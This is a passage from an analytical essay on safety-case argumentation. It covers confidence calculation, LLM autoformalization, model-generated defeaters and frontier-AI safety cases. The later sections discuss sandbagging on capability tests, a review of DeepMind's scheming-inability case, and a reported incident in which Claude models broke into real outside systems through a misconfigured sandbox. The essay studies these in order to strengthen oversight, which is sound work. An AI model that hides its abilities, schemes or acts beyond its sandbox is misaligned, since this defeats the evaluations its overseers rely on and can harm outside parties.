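| Top claim | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence good | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Evidence on one hazard bad | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues had rejected an argument whose uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. The second argument easily passes that test, although the evidence suggests that one hazard is still there, because the good evidence about twenty other hazards outweighs it. A prover could not have derived the conclusion once a reviewer withdrew approval of the premise about that hazard.

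The result also depends on how engineers count hazards. If they describe nineteen of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the average falls from 0.765 to 0.555, even though the system hasn't changed. Graydon and Holloway give the new average as 0.079, apparently because they divided by 21 instead of 3, and conclude that the argument is no longer acceptable. With the corrected figures, the argument would probably still pass, so this counterexample is weaker than they thought, but the drop is still hard to justify.

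The twelve proposals came with little evidence that they work. One group asked 31 master's students to assess arguments and found that its method's results differed from their judgements by about one step on a five-step scale, but it had used the same students to calibrate the method. Another group showed its method to 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but neither this nor the student study shows that the methods produce correct numbers.

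Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests. Different analysts should get similar results from the same argument, different sound arguments for the same system should get similar scores, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. The last test would be the most convincing, but it would be hard to carry out because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

### The case for numbers

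Both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also mention the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before the accident, engineers were seriously worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, while management relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

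Numerical estimates of confidence would be most useful for deciding how much checking is enough. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software at Level D, according to Rushby (2017). A regulator who waives the other 45 objectives for Level D software should have some idea how much confidence is lost.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding up doubts or multiplying confidences. They no longer do so in general, because the results are always very low for large arguments and hardly depend on an argument's structure. Their new method chooses a formula according to how the subclaims relate. For three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the choice makes a great difference:

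| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product of the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part | Average | 0.85 |
| Reasons that overlap completely | Highest confidence | 0.9 |
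| Independent reasons for the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The third row uses the confidence in each subclaim assuming the earlier ones are true. It suits a sequence such as detecting a cyberattack, updating the safety case and taking an AI system offline.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend suitably weighted averages for arguments that go through a list of hazards. But if the parent claim is that the system handles all three hazards, its probability cannot exceed 0.8, the confidence in the weakest subclaim. The average of 0.85 is the probability that the system copes when one of the three hazards arises, if each is equally likely. A regulator might want either number, and should know which one the safety case reports.

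They reply that the example with 21 hazards could never reach the calculation, because in Assurance 2.0 people first decide whether the argument is sound, and nobody would accept a subclaim with such poor support. This is a good answer to that example, but it doesn't address a milder version. Suppose reviewers accept every subclaim with a confidence of at least 90%. They would then accept twenty subclaims at 99% and one at 90%. The average confidence is 98.6%, but the probability that all the subclaims are true is at most 90%.

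Bloomfield and Rushby's method does better with doubts about the hazard list. In one of the Bayesian methods, Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.1%, and confidence in safety fell only from 89% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the list, so their figure would fall from 76.5% to 0.09%.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, avoid such results differently, by calculating a lower limit for belief in the conclusion. Analysts therefore don't have to guess how likely the conclusion is when a premise is false. They report that the method gives the expected values on Graydon and Holloway's examples, but they designed it with those examples in mind, and it has not been tested against accident records.

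### Words with rules

Certus, Diemert and Weber's language, lets engineers describe confidence as "high" or "very low" instead of giving a number. Each term stands for a fuzzy set, which is a set that things can partly belong to. For example, confidence between 0.6 and 0.8 might count fully as "high", and confidence from 0.5 to 0.6 or from 0.8 to 0.9 might count partly. Engineers write rules for each argument step, such as "if either premise is low, the claim is low". Anyone can read the rules, and the rules can include defeaters, which reduce confidence.

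The result still depends on the rule for combining ratings. Certus's built-in rule, FUSE, scores the terms from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", takes the average and rounds down. Twenty premises rated "high" and one rated "very low" average 3.86, which gives "medium", so the one nearly unsupported premise lowers the result by only one level. A rule that passes on the lowest rating would give "very low". Certus makes this choice visible, but engineers still have to decide which rule is right. Diemert and Weber demonstrate the language on a fragment of an automotive safety case, which shows that it can express such rules but not that it improves decisions.

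### Confidence without a single measure

Assurance 2.0 has no single measure of confidence. Reviewers consider whether the argument is sound, whether it has survived attempts to find defeaters, and what risks remain. According to the slides *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, reviewers use probabilities to find weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments, but not to decide whether to accept the system.

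Assessors consider the remaining doubts separately. If a doubt poses a significant risk, the case can't be accepted until someone deals with it. Minor doubts are acceptable if there are few enough of them. For example, a code analysis tool may leave some warnings for people to judge, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten of these might be tolerable but a hundred would not. Small doubts add up here as they do with the fifty premises, but without exact probabilities.

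Practitioners seem to prefer this kind of judgement. The 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed in 2024 preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones, and worried that results were subjective, hard to interpret and untrustworthy.

Nineteen interviews can show why people are reluctant to use numerical methods, but not whether the methods they use instead work better. Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that qualitative methods may be equally unproven, but they consider an unproven number riskier because its apparent precision can lead readers to trust it too much.

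## Using language models to translate arguments into logic

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read, and that the Lean community certified it the day after its release.

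Tokeneer's developers left out some invariants because adding them would have been "very time consuming". The time needed matters much less if an AI system can write proofs of this size, but somebody still has to state correctly what the system should prove.

About a week earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions that correspond to the checks on Alpöge's proof. Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step? Does the formal statement match the informal one? Programs can largely check the first three. Mathematicians had done the work for the fourth in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where anyone could inspect it before a proof existed. Safety engineers have no such library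 to define "the drone avoids obstacles", and Brunel and Cazin's formula for it was missing a pair of brackets and so permitted a crash.

### Translations that lose meaning

Autoformalization, in which an AI model translates natural language into formal statements, reduces the work of writing logical formulas. But it can easily produce a formula that passes every check and still means something different from the original sentence.

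Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, measured how often translation changes a claim's meaning. Google's Gemini Pro reduced each of 285 anonymized claims from real safety cases to a subject, a verb and an object, then turned the result back into English for comparison with the original. The wording matched for 101 claims, and another 148 had small wording changes that kept the meaning. In the other 36, about 13%, the meaning changed or part of it was lost. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became just "complexities", and another claim lost the phrase "necessary to support safe operations".

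At that rate, a safety case with fifty claims would contain about six altered ones. Much of the loss came from the format, since a subject, verb and object leave little room for qualifications. A richer logic and a newer model would presumably do better.

Translating back into English also misses some errors. One of the claims was only a phrase, "Threat assessment by system architecture". Suppose the engineers meant that somebody had performed the assessment, but the model formalized the phrase to mean that the assessment is adequate. The English version would then also include "is adequate", and the original has no verb to contradict it. Treating work as adequate because somebody has done it is close to the bad reasoning about flight crew training that Greenwell and colleagues found.

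Bloomfield also suggests that engineers look again at a claim if a model has trouble formalizing it, because the claim may be too complex or incomplete.

### Several formulas for one sentence

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, ask a model for several candidate formulas instead of one, and use a solver to work out how they are related. They developed the method at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Their main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", for which a model might propose these candidates:

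- TLS_JWT: every request uses mutual TLS, a protocol in which both sides present certificates, and carries a signed token that authorizes payments.
- TLS_IP: every request uses mutual TLS and comes from an approved network address.
- TLS: every request uses mutual TLS.
- CRED: every request carries some valid credential, such as a password-like key, a token or a certificate.

The solver orders them by strength, where a stronger formula implies a weaker one:

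```
TLS_JWT  IMPLIES  TLS  IMPLIES  CRED
TLS_IP   IMPLIES  TLS
```

Acar and Goldweber call this ordering an entailment graph. Even here, "uses mutual TLS" (TLS) and "carries a valid credential" (CRED) are separate symbols, so the solver can derive CRED from TLS only if someone has encoded the background fact that a certificate counts as a credential.

### Guarantees and assumptions

The right formula depends on its use. The payment service's provider must guarantee the rule, so it needs a sufficient formula, meaning that any service that satisfies it also satisfies the rule as intended. If the rule is meant to require payment tokens but the provider enforces only TLS, a service without tokens will pass.

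A customer who relies on the rule needs a necessary formula, one that the rule implies. If the rule guarantees only some valid credential and the customer assumes TLS, they may be depending on certificates that nobody checks. A formula used as an assumption is therefore dangerous if it is too strong, whereas one that is too weak only gives the customer less to rely on. The reverse holds for guarantees, where a formula that is too weak is dangerous and one that is too strong is merely inconvenient.

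The same distinction applies to a safety argument of the form K, S ⊢ R. The formal requirement R should be sufficient for the English one. Each formal premise in K and S should be necessary for the English premise that experts have confirmed, meaning that the English premise implies it. If both conditions hold and the proof is valid, the English conclusion follows from the English premises. Tokeneer's sixth requirement arguably fails the condition on R, because its formula holds even if a thief uses a stolen token.

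### Searching the graph

To find sufficient formulas, the method starts from the strongest candidates and tries to weaken them. Suppose that u is sufficient and v is weaker. Every situation that satisfies v either satisfies u, in which case it obeys the rule, or is an extra case that v allows and u doesn't. So v is sufficient exactly when all the extra cases obey the rule:

```
(v AND NOT u) AND context  IMPLIES  rule
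```

To find necessary formulas, the method starts from the weakest candidates and tries to strengthen them. If the rule implies v, then it also implies the stronger formula u exactly when it implies whatever u adds:

```
rule AND context  IMPLIES  (v IMPLIES u)
```

A solver cannot decide these questions by itself because the rule and usually at least part of the context are in English. A language model, which Acar and Goldweber call the oracle, answers them instead.

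Suppose the payment service handles credit cards on an open network. No list of approved addresses covers all the legitimate traffic, and the card industry's security standard requires proof of authorization specifically for payments. The downward search excludes TLS_IP as impossible and starts from TLS_JWT. Weakening this to TLS would allow services where some requests carry no payment token. The oracle answers that these break the rule, so the search stops at TLS_JWT. The upward search moves from CRED to TLS, then to TLS_JWT. Both searches end at the same formula, so this context leaves no ambiguity among the candidates.

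Now suppose instead that the service must have at least two independent layers of authentication. TLS_JWT and TLS_IP are both sufficient, and neither can be weakened to TLS, which is a single layer. The upward search climbs from CRED to TLS and stops there, because the rule doesn't specify the second layer. The method then writes the remaining ambiguity as a formula:

```
TLS AND NOT JWT AND NOT IP
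```

Here JWT stands for the token requirement by itself, and IP for the approved-address requirement by itself. The formula describes services where every request uses mutual TLS, but at least one request lacks a token and at least one, possibly a different one, comes from an unapproved address. The rule's author then has to decide whether the second layer must be tokens or approved addresses, or whether any other independent layer would do.

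However, one of the oracle's answers in this example looks wrong. A service that requires tokens and approved addresses, but not mutual TLS, also has two independent layers, so the rule doesn't imply TLS and the upward search should have stopped at CRED. The solver ordered the formulas correctly, but a customer who assumed TLS would be relying on something the rule doesn't require.

Acar and Goldweber prove that if the oracle never accepts a false step, every selected formula is safe for its role, even if the candidates are poor. They checked their proofs in Lean. If the oracle wrongly rejects a step, the search only stops early, leaving a guarantee stricter than necessary or an assumption less informative than it could be. But the theorem assumes that the oracle is reliable and that the English is read faithfully, and they write that "no proof can show that a formula captures an English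 sentence."

### How often the method chose safely

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 rules for configuring AWS services. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten candidates for each rule and also served as the oracle. For 44 rules, all the candidates were equivalent. This doesn't prove them right, because candidates from one model can all contain the same misreading. An expert judged the selections for the other 20 after the researchers had deployed conforming and violating configurations to confirm what each rule allows.

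They compared the method with majority vote, which picks the largest group of equivalent formulas, and with Universal Self-Consistency, in which a model is given all the candidates and picks the most consistent one. They also tried removing the graph and querying the same oracle about each candidate separately.

| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejected every candidate |
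|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Oracle without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Majority vote can pick the wrong translation, as it did for a rule that all methods of a web interface must have logging enabled. Four of the ten candidate translations required logging only if the interface had any methods, while three also required it to have at least one method. Majority vote picks the larger group, so an interface with no methods and no logging passes, although AWS treats it as a violation.

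The result without the graph suggests that models judge the difference between two formulas more reliably than they judge a whole formula against a sentence. In three of the 20 cases, the oracle without the graph accepted a formula while rejecting a stronger one that implied it. But zero unsafe selections in only 20 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the test can't establish that the graph is safer than Universal Self-Consistency, which was unsafe in 10% of cases.

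A larger study covered 152 statements, including altered versions of the original rules, and gave the oracle no background briefing. A model flagged 13 of the method's selections as suspect, and manual inspection confirmed that all 13 were too weak. In ten of these cases, no candidate was sufficient, so the method should have reported failure. The program selected a formula instead because it treated the strongest candidates as sufficient without querying the oracle.

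The other three were errors by the oracle. Two concerned a rule that an encryption setting must be "ENABLED". The oracle accepted a formula that also allowed lowercase "enabled", which doesn't switch encryption on. In the third, the oracle treated the remark "(Node.js and Python only)" as limiting the scope of a rule, so it accepted a formula that allowed a Java configuration that AWS cannot deploy.

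Acar and Goldweber count the ten cases without a sufficient candidate as abstentions, which makes 149 of the 152 selections safe. Counting only the formulas that the program produced gives 139, or 91%. Both figures are upper limits, because nobody inspected the selections that the model hadn't flagged, and the same model served as the oracle.

They also used a solver to recheck 30 steps that the oracle had accepted in the smaller study. The solver confirmed 22, refuted one, and couldn't decide the other seven because it lacked facts about AWS, such as which server types use a particular hardware design. The oracle had taken those facts from its English briefing.

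AWS suits this method well because published schemas define the vocabulary and researchers can settle many disputes by deploying a configuration. An engineer formalizing "landed" for the A320's spoilers has neither advantage.

### Trusta and the drafting of arguments

Chen, Deng and Du (2023), in *Trusta*, describe an early attempt to use language models for whole assurance cases. In their desktop tool, a model suggests how to split a claim into subclaims and then proposes a formula for each one. The user can accept or correct both. Solvers check whether the subclaims' formulas imply the parent's and return a counterexample if they don't. (CLARISSA also has a model help extract statements for s(CASP).)

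Chen and colleagues report that, in industrial case studies, Trusta quickly found subtle problems that manual inspection typically misses. This is plausible because solvers are good at finding gaps between formulas. But if the language model misrepresents the system, its subclaims and formulas can all contain the same error and still fit together, leaving no gap for the solver to find.

They also tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and PaLM 2 on generating assurance cases, and found the results 50% to 80% similar to cases written by people. Similarity is a weak measure of safety, because a generated case that matched nine of ten hazards but omitted the one that causes the accident would still score highly.

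The Synthesis Assistant, a research tool that Bloomfield describes, builds arguments from more controlled material. Engineers supply the top claim, the system's structure, the evidence and a set of theories, which are reusable argument fragments in Assurance 2.0, and the tool assembles them into an argument. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to the system. Bloomfield calls the rest "knitting". Whoever writes the theories still supplies the background knowledge.

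### Objections from a model

Models may be more useful for finding what an argument has left out. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two assurance cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. They asked it for defeaters and compared its answers with 123 defeaters that people had already written. The model fully matched more than half of these, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17.

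In many of the misses, the model failed to question an assumption. For example, one claim about the collider assumed that a protection system should watch for the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to watch, since a similar one might cause a false reading. This is a serious weakness, because a proof checker can't find false assumptions of this kind either.

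But for the drone, the model also proposed five reasonable defeaters that the engineers had overlooked. In one, the drone uses extra power because it has to keep dodging something, such as birds that attack it. Gohar and Lutz note that birds attack drones quite often.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports that eight practitioners used a model's suggestions while developing assurance cases and adopted about 32% of the defeaters it generated. The model and the people complemented each other, with about 30% of the defeaters coming only from the model and about 23% only from the people. In a separate review of 171 generated defeaters, about 52% gave concrete information on what was wrong, where and why, while about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair.

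Viger argues that using a model to suggest defeaters is relatively safe, because a false defeater creates unnecessary doubt rather than the unjustified confidence that a false claim would create. The practitioners found the suggestions especially useful as a check after their own first pass. That order probably matters, since people who start from a model's list may not look far beyond it.

*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) measured how far two experts agreed on the quality of the defeaters from that review, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was highest, at 0.442, on how well a defeater identified the part of the argument it challenged. Agreement on the explanation of why a defeater mattered in a car's cruise control system was −0.024, slightly worse than chance.

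Gohar and Lutz reported a kappa of 0.81, but their reviewers were judging whether two defeaters matched. People can apparently recognize a reworded objection much more reliably than they can judge whether it is a good one.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to grade defeaters automatically, using the ratings on which the experts agreed. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean that it made no errors. The software could save reviewers time, but the score measures how well it reproduces the experts' ratings, not whether the highly rated defeaters are the ones most likely to reveal a dangerous flaw.

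Bloomfield tried using two models to estimate how many defeaters remained undiscovered. The method is the same one biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They tag some fish, release them, and count the tagged fish in a second catch. If ChatGPT and Gemini list n₁ and n₂ defeaters and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. With about 40 defeaters, this gave a total of about 70.

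Bloomfield doesn't regard the number as meaningful, partly because the models share training data. If that leads them to produce the same objections, m will be too large and the estimate too low. The models also missed the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although they found its general class.

### Models as reviewers

A model can also review a finished argument. *LLMs as Judges* tests GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on cases from healthcare, cars and computing. The prompts included established review criteria rewritten as logical rules. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but also invented others and made comments too general to help anyone fix the case.

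The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A more useful test for a regulator would be to insert known errors into a safety case and count the errors a model finds and the false alarms it raises. Human reviewers should take the same test, since Greenwell's two readers often disagreed.

All these tests of defeaters and reviews used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable and would probably miss less. But Rohlinger and colleagues measured disagreement between human experts, which a better model won't remove.

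### Knowledge or plausible text

Graydon and Lehman assessed this research for NASA in 2025. They found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, eight of which tested whether the models were effective. Some of the tests asked models questions about GSN and other notations, but the answers are in manuals on the internet. Six checked whether models could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. The models might have seen these examples during training, and the examples were small, academic and omitted much of what real certification requires.

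Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that generalizes to full safety arguments, and they call the tools "experimental". They also argue that automating the typing may save little, because the difficult part of a safety argument is the thinking. Supervising a model is also a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it.

Many published defeaters, such as a power failure, are ways a system can fail that an ordinary safety analysis should already look for. Graydon and Lehman ask whether generating defeaters adds to that analysis or replaces it. To replace it, the language model would have to be at least as good as the method engineers already use.

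Their most general objection is that language models produce text without regard for whether it is true. Such text can still be useful. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is reliable because Lean would have rejected a false step, whatever had produced it. No program can check a premise about drones or runways in this way, so people have to confirm it from tests, records or experience.

GPT-3.5 suggested bird attacks, a real and relevant danger that the engineers had missed, which shows that models can supply useful background knowledge. But it also suggested far-fetched defeaters, including some about budget constraints, and people who knew about drones had to separate the good suggestions from the bad. A model's suggestion should therefore enter a safety case as a question for an expert. Using it directly as an axiom, or letting a model approve a formula on its own, would give it the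 authority of "good_doc" without the review that is supposed to justify that authority.

Whether this arrangement improves safety depends on how the experts behave. Bloomfield found working with the models "somewhat addictive" and warns that it can displace thinking. Researchers could test the effect by giving two groups of engineers the same unpublished safety case with known flaws, along with a language model for one group and a checklist of defeaters from earlier cases for the other. Graydon and Lehman suggest such checklists as an alternative to models, and the checklists would take much less work to validate.

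## Safety cases for frontier AI

Language models can help engineers write safety cases, but their developers also have to show that the models themselves are safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument about hacking. In an inability argument, the model counts as safe because it can't do the harm in question, even without safeguards.

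### The argument in five lines

Goemans and colleagues consider one route to harm at a time. In their main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer has to show that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher. Evaluators can't test this on a real power grid, so they give the model capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. One suite of challenges tests finding vulnerabilities and another tests exploiting them. Evaluators set a score limit for each suite by working out how people at different skill levels would score.

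The published version is a CAE diagram. In logic, its core is:

```
1  score(t) < limit(t)                                         for both suites t
2  elicited(t)                                                 for both suites t
3  score(t) < limit(t) AND elicited(t)  IMPLIES  NOT able(t)   for both suites t
4  NOT able(discovery) AND NOT able(exploitation)  IMPLIES  NOT uplift
5  NOT uplift
```

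Here "elicited(t)" means the tests brought out the model's full ability on suite t, and "able(t)" means the model can reach the limit. "Uplift" means the model makes the non-expert as effective as an apprentice.

A solver confirms that line 5 follows from the other four. If an engineer deletes line 2, the solver returns a counterexample in which the model can turn an amateur into a capable attacker but scores badly on both suites because the tests failed to bring out its ability.

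Writing line 4 requires resolving an ambiguity in the English. Goemans and colleagues consider the tests adequate if failing to beat the limit "in either task suite" means that there is no concern. This could mean failing both suites or failing at least one, and line 4 requires both. On the other reading, a model that exploits vulnerabilities well but can't find new ones would count as harmless, even though an attacker could look up published vulnerabilities. A solver accepts either version, so a person has to decide which one is right.

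### Which premises a machine can check

Lines 2 and 4 each depend on several further premises in the full template. The main ones sort as follows:

| Premise | Can a machine check it? | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Each score is below its limit | Yes | Test results and independent reviews |
| A low score at full ability means that the model can't reach the limit | Yes, it is true by definition | None needed |
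| Every attack is either conventional or novel | Yes, if "novel" means "not conventional" | None needed |
| The limits separate non-experts from apprentices | No | Experiments with people, expert estimates |
| The challenges stand in for attacks on real infrastructure | No | Experiments, expert judgement |
| The evaluators tried hard enough | No | Records of the testing, audits, fine-tuning |
| The model did not hold back on purpose | No | Fine-tuning, trends across models |
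| There is no other way to underestimate the model | No | None, it is an assumption |

Line 4 holds only if the challenges resemble real attacks and the limits are set at the right level. Evaluators can measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. However, volunteers in a study may lack the motivation of real attackers, as Goemans and colleagues point out. A developer under commercial pressure might also choose challenges that its model does badly on. The proof would look the same, because the solver gets only the scores on the chosen challenges.

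Line 2 is no easier to establish. Evaluators try different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). They stop when more work brings little improvement. But this shows only that the evaluators have stopped making much progress, and an attacker with better data might get more out of the same model. Goemans and colleagues mention that a nation state could have a private database of vulnerabilities to train on.

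The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this. They expected fine-tuning to expose a model that was hiding an ability, but noted that this could fail if the training examples were poor.

One remedy for weak testing is to set the limits conservatively. In logic, line 1 then becomes "score(t) + margin(t) < limit(t)". The machine can still check this, but someone has to justify the margin, which is at least a definite number to argue about, unlike the claim that "we tried hard enough".

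The choice of attacks adds another premise. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything worse. This reasoning works for most human students, but AI models sometimes fail at things that people find easy and succeed at things that people find hard.

Novel attacks are a separate problem because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. The template claims that the system "poses no risk" of them, and supports this with evidence that the developer monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case if one appears, and has an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from the safety engineering side, object that the claim has evidence but no argument. A proof would need one, and it would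 have to be something like this:

```
monitoring AND revision AND emergency_plan  IMPLIES  no_novel_risk
```

Few reviewers would accept this line once they saw it, because monitoring detects an attack only after it has begun. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged the weakness by recording two defeaters, that harm could come faster than the response and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. But a diagram can include a claim alongside doubts about it, whereas a prover would have rejected the step until somebody added the missing premise.

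### Plain language held to a deductive standard

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives an argument for the claim about novel attacks without using formal logic. Its method, natural language deductivism, requires every deductive step to be valid and every step from evidence to a claim to pass a credibility threshold set in advance.

To keep the deductive steps simple, the method allows only two rules. One joins separate claims with "and". The other, modus ponens, derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

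The worked example uses invented details. One of its claims is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this, covering monitoring, revision of the safety case and the emergency plan. They don't imply the claim on their own, so the argument includes a warrant that the three activities follow one another without delay. If the activities take three, two and two days, any wait between them, such as for a meeting, pushes the total past seven days. A manager with no training in logic can raise that objection.

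Another step infers the future from the past. The premise is that no novel attack in history has caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection, and the conclusion is that no AI-enabled attack will either. The warrant must be that AI-enabled attacks will be no worse than earlier ones. This is another instance of Graydon's relocated induction. Stating the warrant plainly shows how much it assumes, since the safety case exists because AI might make attacks worse.

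The paper acknowledges that its method does not protect against circular arguments or words that change their meaning. The method also lacks a program like PVS, which let Rushby list the premises that a conclusion depends on and rerun the argument without one of them. Someone could add such a program later, because an argument built from two rules is easy to translate.

The paper also calculates that, for a fragment with just seven components, 95% confidence in the overall claim requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. The team doubted that anyone could be this confident in judgements about future events. It tried having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. Other people can repeat this procedure, which makes it attractive, but its estimates can still be wrong.

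### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it from outside. The core of DeepMind's argument is short:

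```
severe_harm  IMPLIES  stealth AND awareness
NOT stealth  OR  NOT awareness
therefore  NOT severe_harm
```

"Stealth" means being as good as the most skilled humans at acting covertly. "Awareness" means basic situational awareness, roughly whether a model knows what it is and where it is running, and can use that knowledge. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests of the model.

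The argument is valid, so a solver would verify it immediately. The review took six people about one day a week for three months. They first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then used Assurance 2.0 to examine its scope, structure and evidence. They made their own list of ways the model could cause harm before comparing it with DeepMind's. They also built "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate.

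Much of their criticism concerns the first premise. They argue that a model with stealth but no awareness could still do harm if its instructions contain the information it needs. They recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one. If one ability can be enough, the first premise weakens to "severe harm requires stealth or awareness". A solver then finds a counterexample in which the model has stealth, lacks awareness and causes severe harm. The proof works again only if the model has neither ability.

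Even the repaired argument would not cover all the reviewers' scenarios. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access to important systems. The assistant makes a change that looks reasonable, a reviewer approves it, and Google's cloud service later collapses under normal load. The assistant needs neither stealth nor awareness to cause this. DeepMind's paper is about scheming, which this isn't, but the top claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers much more than scheming.

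DeepMind's argument that stealth is necessary also relies on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues dispute this claim by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

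The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, because DeepMind's paper did not define it. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. Knight Capital is a weaker one because it lost less than $500 million.

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to realize that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so a model could fail all nine because it gives up too easily. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities as measured, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

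Would a proof checker have caught these gaps? It depends partly on how an engineer writes the argument down:

| Gap | Would a checker catch it? |
|---|---|
| The top claim is broader than the argument | Yes, if "harm" and "harm through scheming" are separate symbols |
| The tests cover the model alone, but the claim covers the deployed system | Yes, if the model and the system have different types |
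| Evidence supports a claim with no stated reason why | Yes, the proof would lack a premise |
| DeepMind recorded doubts but did not resolve them | Yes, if someone enters them as defeaters |
| "Severe harm" has no definition | No, it would be an uninterpreted symbol |
| Ordinary oversight does not always prevent severe harm | No |
| Most of the awareness tests are alike | No |
| The model might have held back during the tests | Only if the argument makes full effort a premise |

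The second row matters because DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. Barrett and colleagues modelled the deployed system as eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, access controls and human reviewers. An engineer who used the symbol "gemini" for both the system and the language model would get a proof that conflates them, just as using "bank" for both meanings led to the conclusion that the Desert Bank is beside a river. With separate types, the engineer would have to write a premise linking the two, and reviewers could then ask whether a model with tools and a memory is no stealthier than one without.

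The review also has limits. Barrett and colleagues did not know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it purely as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. Bloomfield, who co-created Assurance 2.0, was on the team, so the review was not an independent test of that method. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing the case and said its gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

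### A test environment that was not isolated

One scenario in the April 2026 review begins with a safety researcher testing a model in a sandbox, a supposedly closed environment, that has open access to the internet. That September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet.

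A safety case for running such tests might contain this rule:

```
isolated(environment)  IMPLIES  no_outside_harm
```

The rule is sensible, and a solver would derive "no_outside_harm" as soon as someone entered "isolated(environment)", but the environment was not isolated. Unlike most premises in the hacking template, this one suits a runtime monitor, since a program can check for a route out of the environment before and during a test. But somebody first has to treat isolation as a premise that could fail, which is hard when everyone involved thinks of the environment as a simulation.

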